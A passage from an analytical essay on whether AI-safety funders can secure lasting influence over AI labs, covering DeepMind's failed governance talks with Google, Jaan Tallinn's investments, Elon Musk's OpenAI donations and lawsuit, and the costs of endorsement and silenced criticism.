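The founders did have some leverage, because many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and Google preferred having them work for it at arm's length to losing them to Facebook or Apple. This may explain why Google kept negotiating for so long and, by Hodson's account, had interfered little with DeepMind's research by 2019. But Google could keep the researchers happy by continuing to negotiate, without ever signing an agreement. There is no public evidence that anyone at Google planned this, and the effect on the founders would have been the same either way.

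DeepMind's success made the problem worse. When Google bought it, DeepMind was a promising research group with no important product. In 2016 its Go program, AlphaGo, beat one of the world's best players, and Pichai came to describe AI as the key to Google's future. Each advance gave the founders a stronger reason to want safeguards and gave Google more to lose by granting them. This was a case of the hold-up problem. In 2013 Google couldn't get the company without Hassabis's signature, but by 2018 it already had what the founders were offering to share.

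Google also had defensible reasons to refuse. It was covering DeepMind's heavy losses, and its directors answered to shareholders who might reasonably ask why the company should spend $15 billion on a laboratory it didn't control. An independent DeepMind might have been no safer if it had come to depend on another company for computing power, as OpenAI did.

### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis later concluded that the talks had been futile. In Mallaby's account, he came to believe that trust and a say in decisions do more for safety than a legal structure. The OpenAI crisis partly supports this view, because the directors there had an excellent legal structure and still lost to people whom the staff trusted more.

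Hassabis's own career also supported him for a time. Two years after the talks ended, Google put him in charge of the merged laboratory, which gave him Google Brain's researchers as well as his own, something no term sheet had offered him. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, recalls earlier Reuters reporting that Hassabis had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. Still, an executive who can discourage a profitable project has real authority, which he can use on questions that no contract foresaw. If he had left in 2017 with $5 billion, he would have had no say over what Google did with AI.

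On 1 April 2026, Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for overseeing military contracts, which he had designed to be easy to accept. A seven-person panel, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would advise the company and could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Executives could overrule the panel, but an annual report to AI staff would disclose when they had. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy officials evaluate the proposal. By Turner's account, they passed him to their subordinates, who liked the idea but expected an answer to take months. Google signed the Pentagon deal in April.

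Turner warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, and Hassabis may have argued against the deal without Turner knowing. He may also have supported it, given what he had said about working with governments. Neither possibility gives a funder much reassurance. If Hassabis objected, his position at the company was not enough to stop the deal. If he agreed, he had changed his mind since insisting on the 2014 clause, and nobody else had the right to insist on it.

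On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. In the staff memos published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Hassabis presented this as his own decision, made to concentrate on the larger questions as AGI came close. He would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu and work with Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described the change alongside employee protests, delayed models and the loss of several leading researchers.

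A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. Cai called the changes a further erosion of the laboratory's autonomy. Google disputes that power is moving from London to its California headquarters, and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research freedom. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a laboratory can choose its own research topics without any say over who buys the results.

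Hassabis's influence had always depended on Google's consent. Pichai could widen his role in 2023 and agree to narrow it in 2026 without any outside body's approval. All advisory influence depends on consent in this way, and influence based on trust has the further drawback of being tied to one person. Turner had built his proposal around Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who would have appointed the panel. Dean left to start a company on the day Hassabis changed jobs.

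Hassabis still wants some formal safeguards. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body for AI, modelled on the private, government-supervised regulator of Wall Street brokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body's board would have an independent majority. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing its tests could later become compulsory. This would give outsiders more power than the independents on his nine-member board would have had, and a rule binding every company would not put Google at a disadvantage to its rivals.

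### The move of the responsibility team

Three weeks after Hassabis stepped back, the press reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* traces the story to the Wall Street Journal, which had seen an internal email and message-board discussions.

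These reports are probably all based on the Journal's, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. But two people had already told Cai that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced to staff on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would move into corporate Google. Google did not deny the transfer in its reply to the Journal, saying that it was bringing its responsibility teams closer together and strengthening their ability to inform safety work. There is therefore good evidence of a plan to move the team, and the dispute is over what effect the move will have.

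Other safety researchers were staying at DeepMind, so "safety team" is too broad a label for the group. Its work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Members feared that they would lose access to Gemini's developers and might then not know what to test for. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying, but Google refused.

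In 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsibility teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Two years later, Google moved a team of testers out of DeepMind. The new arrangement may work well if the testers keep their access, but nobody outside Google can yet tell whether they have. DeepMind had no right to keep the team, and a board with independent members might at least have asked why it was being moved.

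### How readily an owner grants control

DeepMind's founders tried for about six years to get a share of control over the company, which Google already owned, and failed. A funder should consider such a request much less likely to succeed than a request for an ordinary board seat like Open Philanthropy's.

The estimated chance that the harder request will be granted depends on how one counts the past failures. With the same neutral starting point as in the earlier base-rate example, a single failure gives the next attempt a 33 per cent chance of success. Counting the two term sheets, the 2017 plan and the final round of talks as four separate failures lowers this to 17 per cent. The record is closer to one failure than to four, because the same people were bargaining over the same company each time. But Google's reasons for refusing would apply to almost any owner of a valuable AI laboratory,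 which supports the lower figure. Using 0.2 instead of 0.8 for *granted* in the earlier illustrative table would have reduced the surviving share from 3.6 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

The 2014 conditions complicate this, because Google did grant them. Hassabis obtained a safety board and a ban on military use while he could still refuse to sell, and obtained nothing comparable afterwards. Google later failed to keep the military ban. The safety board is harder to classify, because Google agreed to it but it met only once, which gave no one a working right. A funder should count such a board as granted only when it has members, a schedule of meetings and a defined set of decisions that it can block.

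Negotiations alone should barely raise a funder's estimate of *granted*. Two term sheets and an announcement to the staff looked like progress, but none of them bound Google to anything. A funder who is told that the governance terms will follow after the money should count only what the company has already signed.

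## Investors and donors without control: Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk

DeepMind's founders asked for votes and did not get them. Some safety funders buy a small block of shares or make a gift without ever asking for votes, and hope that the company will listen to them. Jaan Tallinn bought shares in DeepMind and Anthropic, and by 2023 he thought his plan had failed. Elon Musk gave money to OpenAI and later sued it.

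### A small shareholder with a voice

Tallinn wanted to displace investors who didn't care about the risks and to have a voice in the companies he backed, as he explained in 2024 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. His main constraint was to avoid speeding the companies up, so he always tried to be a small investor.

His stake in DeepMind fits that description. His fund invested in the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, worth roughly $6 million at the price Google paid. His board seat gave him more influence than his shares did.

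Anthropic is a weaker example of investing without control, because Tallinn led its $124 million first round in 2021, and a lead investor usually negotiates the terms that the other investors accept. Tallinn was ambivalent about the company from the start. He told Semafor that a safety-focused laboratory was a great thing to have, but that creating one was also "proliferation", since another competitor might make everyone move faster.

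Tallinn could have joined Anthropic's board but chose not to. He later said that joining would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on AI risk. He instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he thought would represent his concerns well. Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024. Tallinn is not known to have had any right to name a successor, so he was in much the same position as Open Philanthropy after Helen Toner replaced Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board.

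### "Plan A failed"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic and the other AI labs that Tallinn had funded did not sign. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor the following month. He complained of a dissonance between being concerned in private and publicly avoiding any step that would address the problem.

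The letter was a harsh test of an investor's influence. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company never signs petitions, so we can't tell from its refusal how it responded to Tallinn's advice in private. Tallinn has said that the organisers chose a six-month deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause could happen without government intervention, so they can't have been very surprised when the companies carried on. But safety funders most need influence when they request something expensive, such as a pause, and owning shares didn't get Tallinn the pause he asked for.

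Tallinn still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen. He credited it with delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, over safety concerns, and with devising a way to train models on a written set of principles. He probably caused neither. According to people who spoke to Semafor, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and they would probably have been cautious whoever owned the shares. Tallinn worried that even a careful company was doing something too dangerous, and he wasn't sure anyone should be doing it.

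Three years later, Tallinn was more definite about the limits of his influence. In Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, recorded in April 2026, he said he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. Anthropic's board had grown, so each stakeholder had less of a voice, and decisions came so quickly that he found them hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area.

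Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of a powerful new model, Mythos. He said he had not, at least directly, but he regarded the delay as the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies won't regulate themselves. Tallinn may deserve some credit for backing the people who made the decision, but a funder should count choosing founders well separately from having a say over what they do afterwards.

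Tallinn has moved most of his effort outside the companies. In 2023 he favoured a government cap on the computing power used to train a model. He spent the next few years trying to shape legislation, but says this did not get far with the current US administration, and by 2026 he was trying to build public demand for rules. He was still investing when he spoke to Manifold in 2024, though a full-time team handled most of it. He says he is on good terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. If someone with that much access expects more from public pressure than from private conversation, a funder with less access should be wary of paying much for influence.

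### Why displacing careless money achieves little

Taking an indifferent investor's place helps only if the new shareholder changes what the company does, and a 1 per cent holding seldom decides a vote. The investor who missed out can also put the money into the next round or a competitor, so Tallinn's purchase hardly reduces the total that indifferent investors put into the industry.

Tallinn told Manifold that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on building AI infrastructure. At that rate, Anthropic's entire first funding round would cover a little over an hour of spending. Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic, reported in 2023, was more than twice the size of that round. A company with such large backers loses very little if a small shareholder sells in protest.

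Tallinn's rule against speeding companies up adds to the difficulty, because investments that give him more leverage also tend to speed up the work more. Suppose, with invented figures, that he offers a company $10 million and that it has a 95 per cent chance of finding the same sum elsewhere. His investment then adds only $500,000 to the company's expected funds, so it does little to speed up the work, but threatening to withhold it gives him almost no leverage. If the company has only a 30 per cent chance of replacing his money, it has to take his conditions seriously, but his investment then adds $7 million to its expected funds.

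He kept his investment small to have a clear conscience. That is a reasonable way to limit the harm an investment does, but an investor who does the same should value decisive influence at close to zero and count only the value of giving advice.

The exception is the first round, in 2021. Anthropic had no product and AI investment was far smaller than it is now, so its founders had more reason to accept conditions from a lead investor. Tallinn had already accepted some risk of acceleration by leading the round, and he was never going to be in a better position to ask for something in return. He could have asked for a lasting right to appoint a director, or for a veto over changes to the company's charter, though the founders might have refused.

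### Musk's gifts and his demand for control

Musk had much more leverage over OpenAI because he was its main source of money for its first few years. The usual figure for his gifts is $38 million, though an earlier court filing put them at $44 million between 2016 and 2020.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed far more money for computing power, and discussed setting up a for-profit company to raise it. Sam Altman testified that Musk insisted on total control of the new company at first. The Californian television station KTVU reported in its *Live updates* from the trial that Altman said Musk had suggested taking 90 per cent of the equity, and that his later proposals always gave him a majority. When the others asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk supposedly replied that perhaps it should pass to his children.

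The talks broke down that September. Musk then told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit. Early in 2018 he tried again to take control, either through a majority stake or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. His co-founders refused, and he left the board that February.

Musk's demand for a commitment was well timed because OpenAI still depended on him. But he is not known to have obtained a signed agreement, and he kept donating anyway. OpenAI's lawyers dated his last contribution to September 2020, eighteen months after OpenAI had publicly set up its for-profit company. Donating for so long after the change made it easier for OpenAI to argue later that he hadn't minded it.

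A donor who withdraws support to keep a charity away from commercial money may lead the charity to seek that money sooner. Altman told the court that Musk had abandoned OpenAI and left it in a very difficult position, OPB reported. However, given the price of computing power, OpenAI would probably have needed an investor of Microsoft's size even if Musk had stayed.

### The lawsuit and the verdict

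Musk sued OpenAI in state court in February 2024 and refiled in federal court that August. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that the court declined to halt OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, seven months before the verdict. Even if Musk had won, the judge would have had to undo a change that investors and employees had already relied on.

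In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss Musk's claim that OpenAI had won his $38 million with false promises of remaining a nonprofit, according to Law360. Two claims eventually went to the jury. The first, breach of a charitable trust, was that OpenAI had received the money for a particular charitable purpose and used it for something else. The second, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants had kept benefits they ought in fairness to give up. Musk wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

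Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sarah Eddy, representing OpenAI, said in her closing argument that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's gifts, or any commitment by OpenAI's leaders to keep it running as a nonprofit. She added that Musk had joined many discussions about creating a for-profit arm before he left the board. The jury had also seen recorded testimony in which Sam Teller, once Musk's chief of staff, said he had never heard of any conditions on the donations.

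Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, answered that Musk had never opposed a for-profit subsidiary that supported the nonprofit, but objected to one that had overshadowed it and made its executives rich. The distinction is sensible, but it meant Musk needed the jury to find an unrecorded promise and then work out how large a subsidiary that promise allowed.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the charity had lost anything. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, said the nonprofit had turned $60 million into $200 billion. Molo replied that a bank robber who takes $1 million can't defend himself by pointing to the $100 million he left behind.

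The jury did not have to choose between these accounts because it found on 18 May 2026, after about two hours, that Musk had missed the legal deadlines of two to three years. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* explains that he knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure years before he sued. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and said substantial evidence supported it. The verdict form, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reproduces, confirms that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. No court has decided whether OpenAI made Musk a binding promise or broke one.

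Musk called the result a technicality. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the verdict set a precedent for looting charities. No ruling on an appeal has been reported as of early December 2026. If he wins, the most likely result is a further hearing on the claims themselves, since the jury decided only that they were filed too late.

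### How far Musk resembles other safety funders

Open Philanthropy wanted one vote on OpenAI's board, and Tallinn turned down a seat at Anthropic. Altman testified that Musk, by contrast, wanted to own most of OpenAI. As a defendant, Altman had strong reason to make Musk look bad, but the other founders did refuse to give Musk control. Altman said they refused for safety reasons, because no single person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

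Some of OpenAI's staff thought Musk's plans were dangerous. Josh Achiam, who still works there, testified about a meeting in February 2018 at which Musk told employees why he was leaving. Achiam understood him to want to build AGI very fast, before someone worse did, and told him that this sounded reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei later presented Achiam with a golden jackass trophy from his colleagues. Achiam holds OpenAI shares worth more than $50 million, so he isn't a neutral witness either. But Musk did start a for-profit rival, xAI, in 2023.

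A funder estimating a base rate shouldn't count Musk as another person who was promised influence and didn't get it. It isn't clear what OpenAI promised him, and he left after seeking much more than a say and failing to get it. His lawsuit is better evidence about whether donors can enforce their conditions, because a court would apply the same deadlines to a donor with purer motives.

### What makes a donor's conditions enforceable

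Musk's first problem was that he had no document setting out his condition. Even a written condition that OpenAI "remain a nonprofit" would have been too vague, because OpenAI's nonprofit still exists and, as Eddy told the jury, still controls the company. A usable condition would require, for instance, that the nonprofit keep a majority of the votes in any company that uses its research, and that it not sell those votes without the donor's consent.

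The document would also have to specify the remedy for a breach. A right to a refund would have been nearly worthless. OPB gives OpenAI's value at the time of the verdict as $852 billion, and $38 million is less than 0.005 per cent of that. A company would readily pay so little to get out of an expensive promise. The donor needs a remedy that grows with the company, such as a transfer of shares to another charity, or one that blocks the change.

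Someone must also have the right to sue, which lawyers call *standing*. In the United States, a state's attorney general normally enforces a charity's obligations, and a donor who has completed a gift often can't sue over it unless the agreement reserves that right. Standing did not stop Musk from getting to trial, but he had to proceed without California's attorney general, who declined to join his case in April 2025. A donor can avoid some of this uncertainty by making the gift under a contract that names who may enforce it, preferably including an organisation that will outlast the donor's interest.

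Suing promptly is hard when a company changes gradually. OpenAI announced its profit-making company in March 2019. A three-year limit starting then would have expired in March 2022, before the harm was easy to describe and eight months before the release of ChatGPT made the company famous. In 2019, the nonprofit still controlled its subsidiary, investors' profits were capped, and a donor who sued could have pointed to hardly any visible harm. Many companies change this gradually, and each step can look too small to justify suing people the donor still hopes to influence.

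A donor can plan for that when drafting the agreement. The agreement could require the company to give written notice of any change to its structure, so that nobody can dispute when the donor found out, and could suspend the legal deadline while the two sides negotiate. It could also require the company to certify each year that it is meeting the conditions before it receives the next instalment. A false certificate would be a new breach with a clear date. These terms would have been easy to ask for in 2017, when Musk was paying most of OpenAI's bills.

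## What seeking influence costs the funder

A funder seeking influence makes most of its commitments at the start and gains the influence, if at all, years later. When Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant in 2017, it committed $30 million, its reputation and a good deal of Holden Karnofsky's time. What it got in return depended on how OpenAI would behave long afterwards.

None of the five factors reduces these costs. If a company ignores the funder's director, the funder doesn't get back the credibility it lent, and the company has still done the research that the money paid for. The costs therefore need their own estimate, which has to cover more than the easily measured size of the gift.

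### What an endorsement is worth

Ben Hoffman argued in April 2017 that the low dollar price of OpenAI's board seat was a sign that Open Philanthropy had given up a lot besides money to get it. The grant came to 3 per cent of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. He reasoned that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support.

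Several readers disagreed. One asked why OpenAI would need anyone's approval when it had famous founders and could hire whoever it wanted. Another had never heard anyone cite Open Philanthropy's involvement as proof that OpenAI took safety seriously. Hoffman answered that he was worried about newcomers. Someone deciding a year later where to work or donate would see that the main funder backed OpenAI, hear no objection from the other groups it funded, and assume that experts agreed.

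A third reader pointed out that pledges aren't cash, so $30 million might have been a much larger share of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman thought this didn't help Open Philanthropy's case. A grant big enough to matter would help expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the danger, and a smaller one would not explain what OpenAI wanted from the deal.

OpenAI may just have wanted Karnofsky's advice, especially if Sam Altman offered the board seat as casually as Dustin Moskovitz remembers. When someone made a similar suggestion, Hoffman replied that OpenAI could have asked Karnofsky over to talk without a donation or a board seat. That is a good reason to think visible support was part of the exchange, but it doesn't show how much the support was worth, and nobody has measured how many people it persuaded.

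Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital money, has written that he declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, at a valuation of $1 billion. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He suspected that Anthropic had invited people from the safety community partly to gain their implicit endorsement.

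Dai also considered whether Anthropic wanted these investors to hold it to account. But as he recalled the terms, they would have invested through a pooled vehicle whose manager held all the votes. Anthropic told him this was common among technology startups, and he accepted that. On these terms, investors would have lent the company their reputation without gaining decisive influence, so the influence would not have justified the investment even without a discount.

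Refusing to invest was also expensive. Anthropic's market value was around $1 trillion in late November 2026, so a stake from that round could have grown several hundredfold, even after dilution from later share issues. Dai could have spent the gain on safety work. Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, wrote that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate too. He was certain Anthropic would have raised the same money without him, but he thought it plausible, though unclear, that being able to cite safety-minded investors had helped the company recruit its first employees.

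### The people who follow

If Tallinn is right about recruitment, an endorsement can help a company more than the money that comes with it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. The company still recruits there. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

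Careers advisers strengthened the connection. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a complaint to 80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers with a large social benefit, about its job board. The board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, although some looked more like lobbying or engineering support. A reader who trusted the list could take a job that mainly helped the company build better products.

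In the 2023 discussion that Remmelt started, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that people with effective altruist or similar motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. He did not base this guess on a calculation, and he said it was higher than the guesses of most people he talked to. He also thought that the grant had not caused most of these people to work at OpenAI.

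If the grant was responsible for 5 per cent of that effect, a share invented for illustration, it brought advanced AI forward by between nine and 55 days. Greenblatt still thought it was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best grant, because he believed having these people at OpenAI was probably good overall. Some did safety work, and others gained influence over the company, even if their capabilities work was harmful on its own.

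Another participant, Nick Laing, was surprised that hiring effective altruists instead of other people could have made so much difference. His surprise is reasonable, because OpenAI paid well, worked on exciting problems, and would have filled many of the same jobs with capable people who had no connection to Open Philanthropy. The relevant loss is how much more the effective altruists contributed than their likely replacements would have, which could be a lot for a few exceptional researchers and close to nothing for everyone else.

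### Whether $30 million made OpenAI faster

Moskovitz saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, created its for-profit company before 2019, and raised funds from investors before then too. The original donors might also have given more. He even hoped that by taking part, Open Philanthropy had slowed things down.

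A forum member replied that survival was the wrong test, because research depends on luck and a laboratory with more money can try more experiments before it has to impress an investor. He compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of an impressive result. On those figures, an extra $30 million adds 26 percentage points to the chance of at least one success if the laboratory has no other money. It adds 9.5 points if the laboratory already has $100 million, and only about 0.001 points if it has $1 billion.

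OpenAI was probably closer to the middle case than to the last. Even Elon Musk, its largest donor, gave only about $38 million, and most of the $1 billion never arrived as donations. The grant was therefore too large to ignore, and Moskovitz's argument depends on the assumption that someone else would have replaced it.

Moskovitz replied that to stay open, OpenAI would have needed only a result good enough to raise another $30 million, not one worth $1 billion. As a director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had seen investors pay for pure research based on a good story and modest milestones. His argument seems likely to be right, given OpenAI's founders. But he was defending a decision made with his own money, and a company that has to raise money early may spend months doing so or abandon a promising experiment. The grant probably sped OpenAI up a little, but much less than the people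 who went to work there did.

### A little more speed for a little more safety

Laing suggested that if the grant had contributed even 0.001 per cent to the race between AI companies, it might have done more harm than good. Greenblatt replied that speeding up the race by 0.001 per cent while making OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade. He added that the answer depended heavily on the numbers, and that the real speed-up was probably far greater than 0.001 per cent.

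The trade is good only if the greater focus does more good than the speed-up does harm. Laing's instinct was that a 0.1 per cent speed-up would outweigh a 5 per cent gain in focus, though he said a decent argument might change his mind. If he is right, each percentage point of speed does more than 50 times as much harm as a percentage point of focus does good.

The table counts each percentage point of extra focus as one unit of good, so Greenblatt's 5 per cent is worth five units. It subtracts the harm of the speed-up at two possible ratios. The last two rows express the nine and 55 days from the staffing example as a share of ten years.

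| Speed-up | Net result if speed does 10 times the harm | Net result if speed does 50 times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 per cent | +4.99 | +4.95 |
| 0.1 per cent | +4 | 0 |
| 0.25 per cent | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| 1.5 per cent | −10 | −70 |

The grant looks excellent at either ratio if the figure is 0.001 per cent, which is less than an hour in ten years, and terrible at both if it is 1.5 per cent. Between those figures, two people who agree on every fact about the grant can still disagree about whether it was a mistake, because they weigh speed differently.

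The 5 per cent was also only an assumption. If half of it would have happened without Karnofsky, the gain falls to 2.5 units, which the 0.25 per cent speed-up cancels even at the lower ratio. Focus is also hard to measure. One participant thought the grant had been worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over four years. Will Aldred replied that companies' use of computing power was growing by roughly 4.2 times a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the total four years later.

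### Criticism that nobody hears

A funder that relies on advisory influence has a reason not to criticize management in public. An investor may also fear being excluded from later funding rounds. If they stay quiet, the public doesn't hear criticism from some of the people who know the company best, and the company faces less outside pressure.

Dai made this complaint after the OpenAI crisis of November 2023. He wrote that safety advocates had generally avoided criticising Altman or OpenAI in public, and that Helen Toner had apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper. His general claim is hard to check, since criticism that people keep to themselves leaves no record. The apology did little to protect Toner's position, as Altman allegedly kept trying to remove her from the board.

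OpenAI also had a legal means of keeping former employees quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose summary Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees ever to criticise the company, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*.

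Getahun reported for Business Insider that Altman said OpenAI had never used the provision to take anyone's equity and that he hadn't known about it. OpenAI then promised to leave vested equity alone and to release former staff from the one-sided terms. *OpenAI Fallout* questions whether everyone received that message, since anyone still under the agreement couldn't say so. Open Philanthropy's seat didn't cause these agreements, but a funder that encourages talented people to work at a company should count the risk that they will leave unable to warn anyone about it.

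Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed him among the former employees it urged to say publicly whether they were free to criticise the company, since officials may struggle to judge a company they cannot criticise. Christiano did not confirm that he had signed the standard agreement until September 2026, after a reader asked him. He said he had held no OpenAI shares when he took the government job, and he disputed some claims about what the agreement meant. For years, outsiders could not tell whether his silence had done any harm.

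The question came up because Christiano had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He put the risk of catastrophe at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Directors can evidently still express alarm in public. Some commenters objected that he had softened his tone because of his new role, while another found the statement starker than his earlier writing. He had become more worried, so both could be right.

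One commenter defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up some of their freedom to speak publicly, while others stay outside and speak freely. This works if enough well-informed people remain outside, but it works badly if the same funder pays for both groups and the outsiders worry about embarrassing it. Dai suggested that backers make their freedom to criticise an explicit, public condition of their support, and use it often enough that nobody forgets they have it.

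### Shares, relatives and future donations

Conflicts of interest affect the funder's judgement. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main funders, were early investors in the company. A spokesperson said Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

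The transfer removes personal profit as a motive for going easy on Anthropic. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic prospers, so even a grantmaker who cares only about doing good has a reason to hope the share price rises. That grantmaker may therefore give the company the benefit of the doubt. In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter argued that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the risks are this ambiguous.

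Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which Pollard valued at $112 billion at the price of the November 2026 share sale. By comparison, Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. The shares have fallen since the first day of trading, the pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to causes such as malaria prevention. But even a small fraction of it could greatly increase the budgets of the groups that evaluate AI companies.

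Anthropic's safety policy recommends that outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company check its claims. Karnofsky, who led its latest revision, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best suited to the job. Transformer found that these groups handled the problem differently. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large laboratories. Several other groups had published no policy on gifts from the laboratories' employees.

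Donors can affect what gets said without threatening anyone. If they prefer projects that help Anthropic manage its risks over campaigns to stop it, the organisations running those projects will grow faster. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." She is disappointed not to have been funded, and a funder may think a campaign ineffective for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. But Coefficient Giving's ties to the company make the accusation hard to disprove. Transformer, which reported the accusation, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

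Prominent safety researchers still broke openly with Anthropic just before the share sale, when the prospect of donations was greatest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. He left after four months, before any of his equity vested, and told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Kokotajlo had far more at stake when he spoke out, but a funder can't expect many people to do the same.

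### The break-even rule

Seeking influence is worthwhile only if the surviving share of decisive influence is greater than (C − A) ÷ D. As in the earlier formula, C is the total cost, A is the value of advice, and D is the full value of decisive influence.

In the earlier example of a $20 million gift for influence worth $50 million, 40 per cent of the influence had to survive to justify the gift if the advice was worth nothing. If extra speed, lost criticism and biased judgement do another $15 million of harm, the required share rises to 70 per cent. Including the advice, valued earlier at $10.9 million, lowers it to about 48 per cent, still far above the 3.6 per cent that survived in the illustrative table. If the gift and the harm together exceed the value of the advice by more than $50 million, even perfectly secure influence can't justify the gift.

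The funder should count each harm only once. An endorsement may attract staff who then speed up the company's research, so treating the endorsement, the staff and the speed as separate harms could count the same loss three times. It is safer to count only the final effects on the world, such as how much sooner a dangerous system arrives or which warnings the public never hears.

When most of the influence is likely to disappear, reducing the costs can be more effective than negotiating for more power. If 3.6 per cent of the promised influence survives, each $1 million of avoidable cost cancels the benefit of about $28 million of promised influence. A funder can publish its concerns alongside the grant, reserve the right to criticise the company, and forbid its own representatives to hold shares in the company. These precautions are useful even if the company never listens to the funder's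 director.

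## Influence that lasted, and the case for a smaller discount

The failures at OpenAI and DeepMind are well documented, but some people who know that history still think the OpenAI grant was a good bet. If they are right, a funder who discounts promised influence by 90% or more may be turning down good opportunities.

### The odds in November 2023

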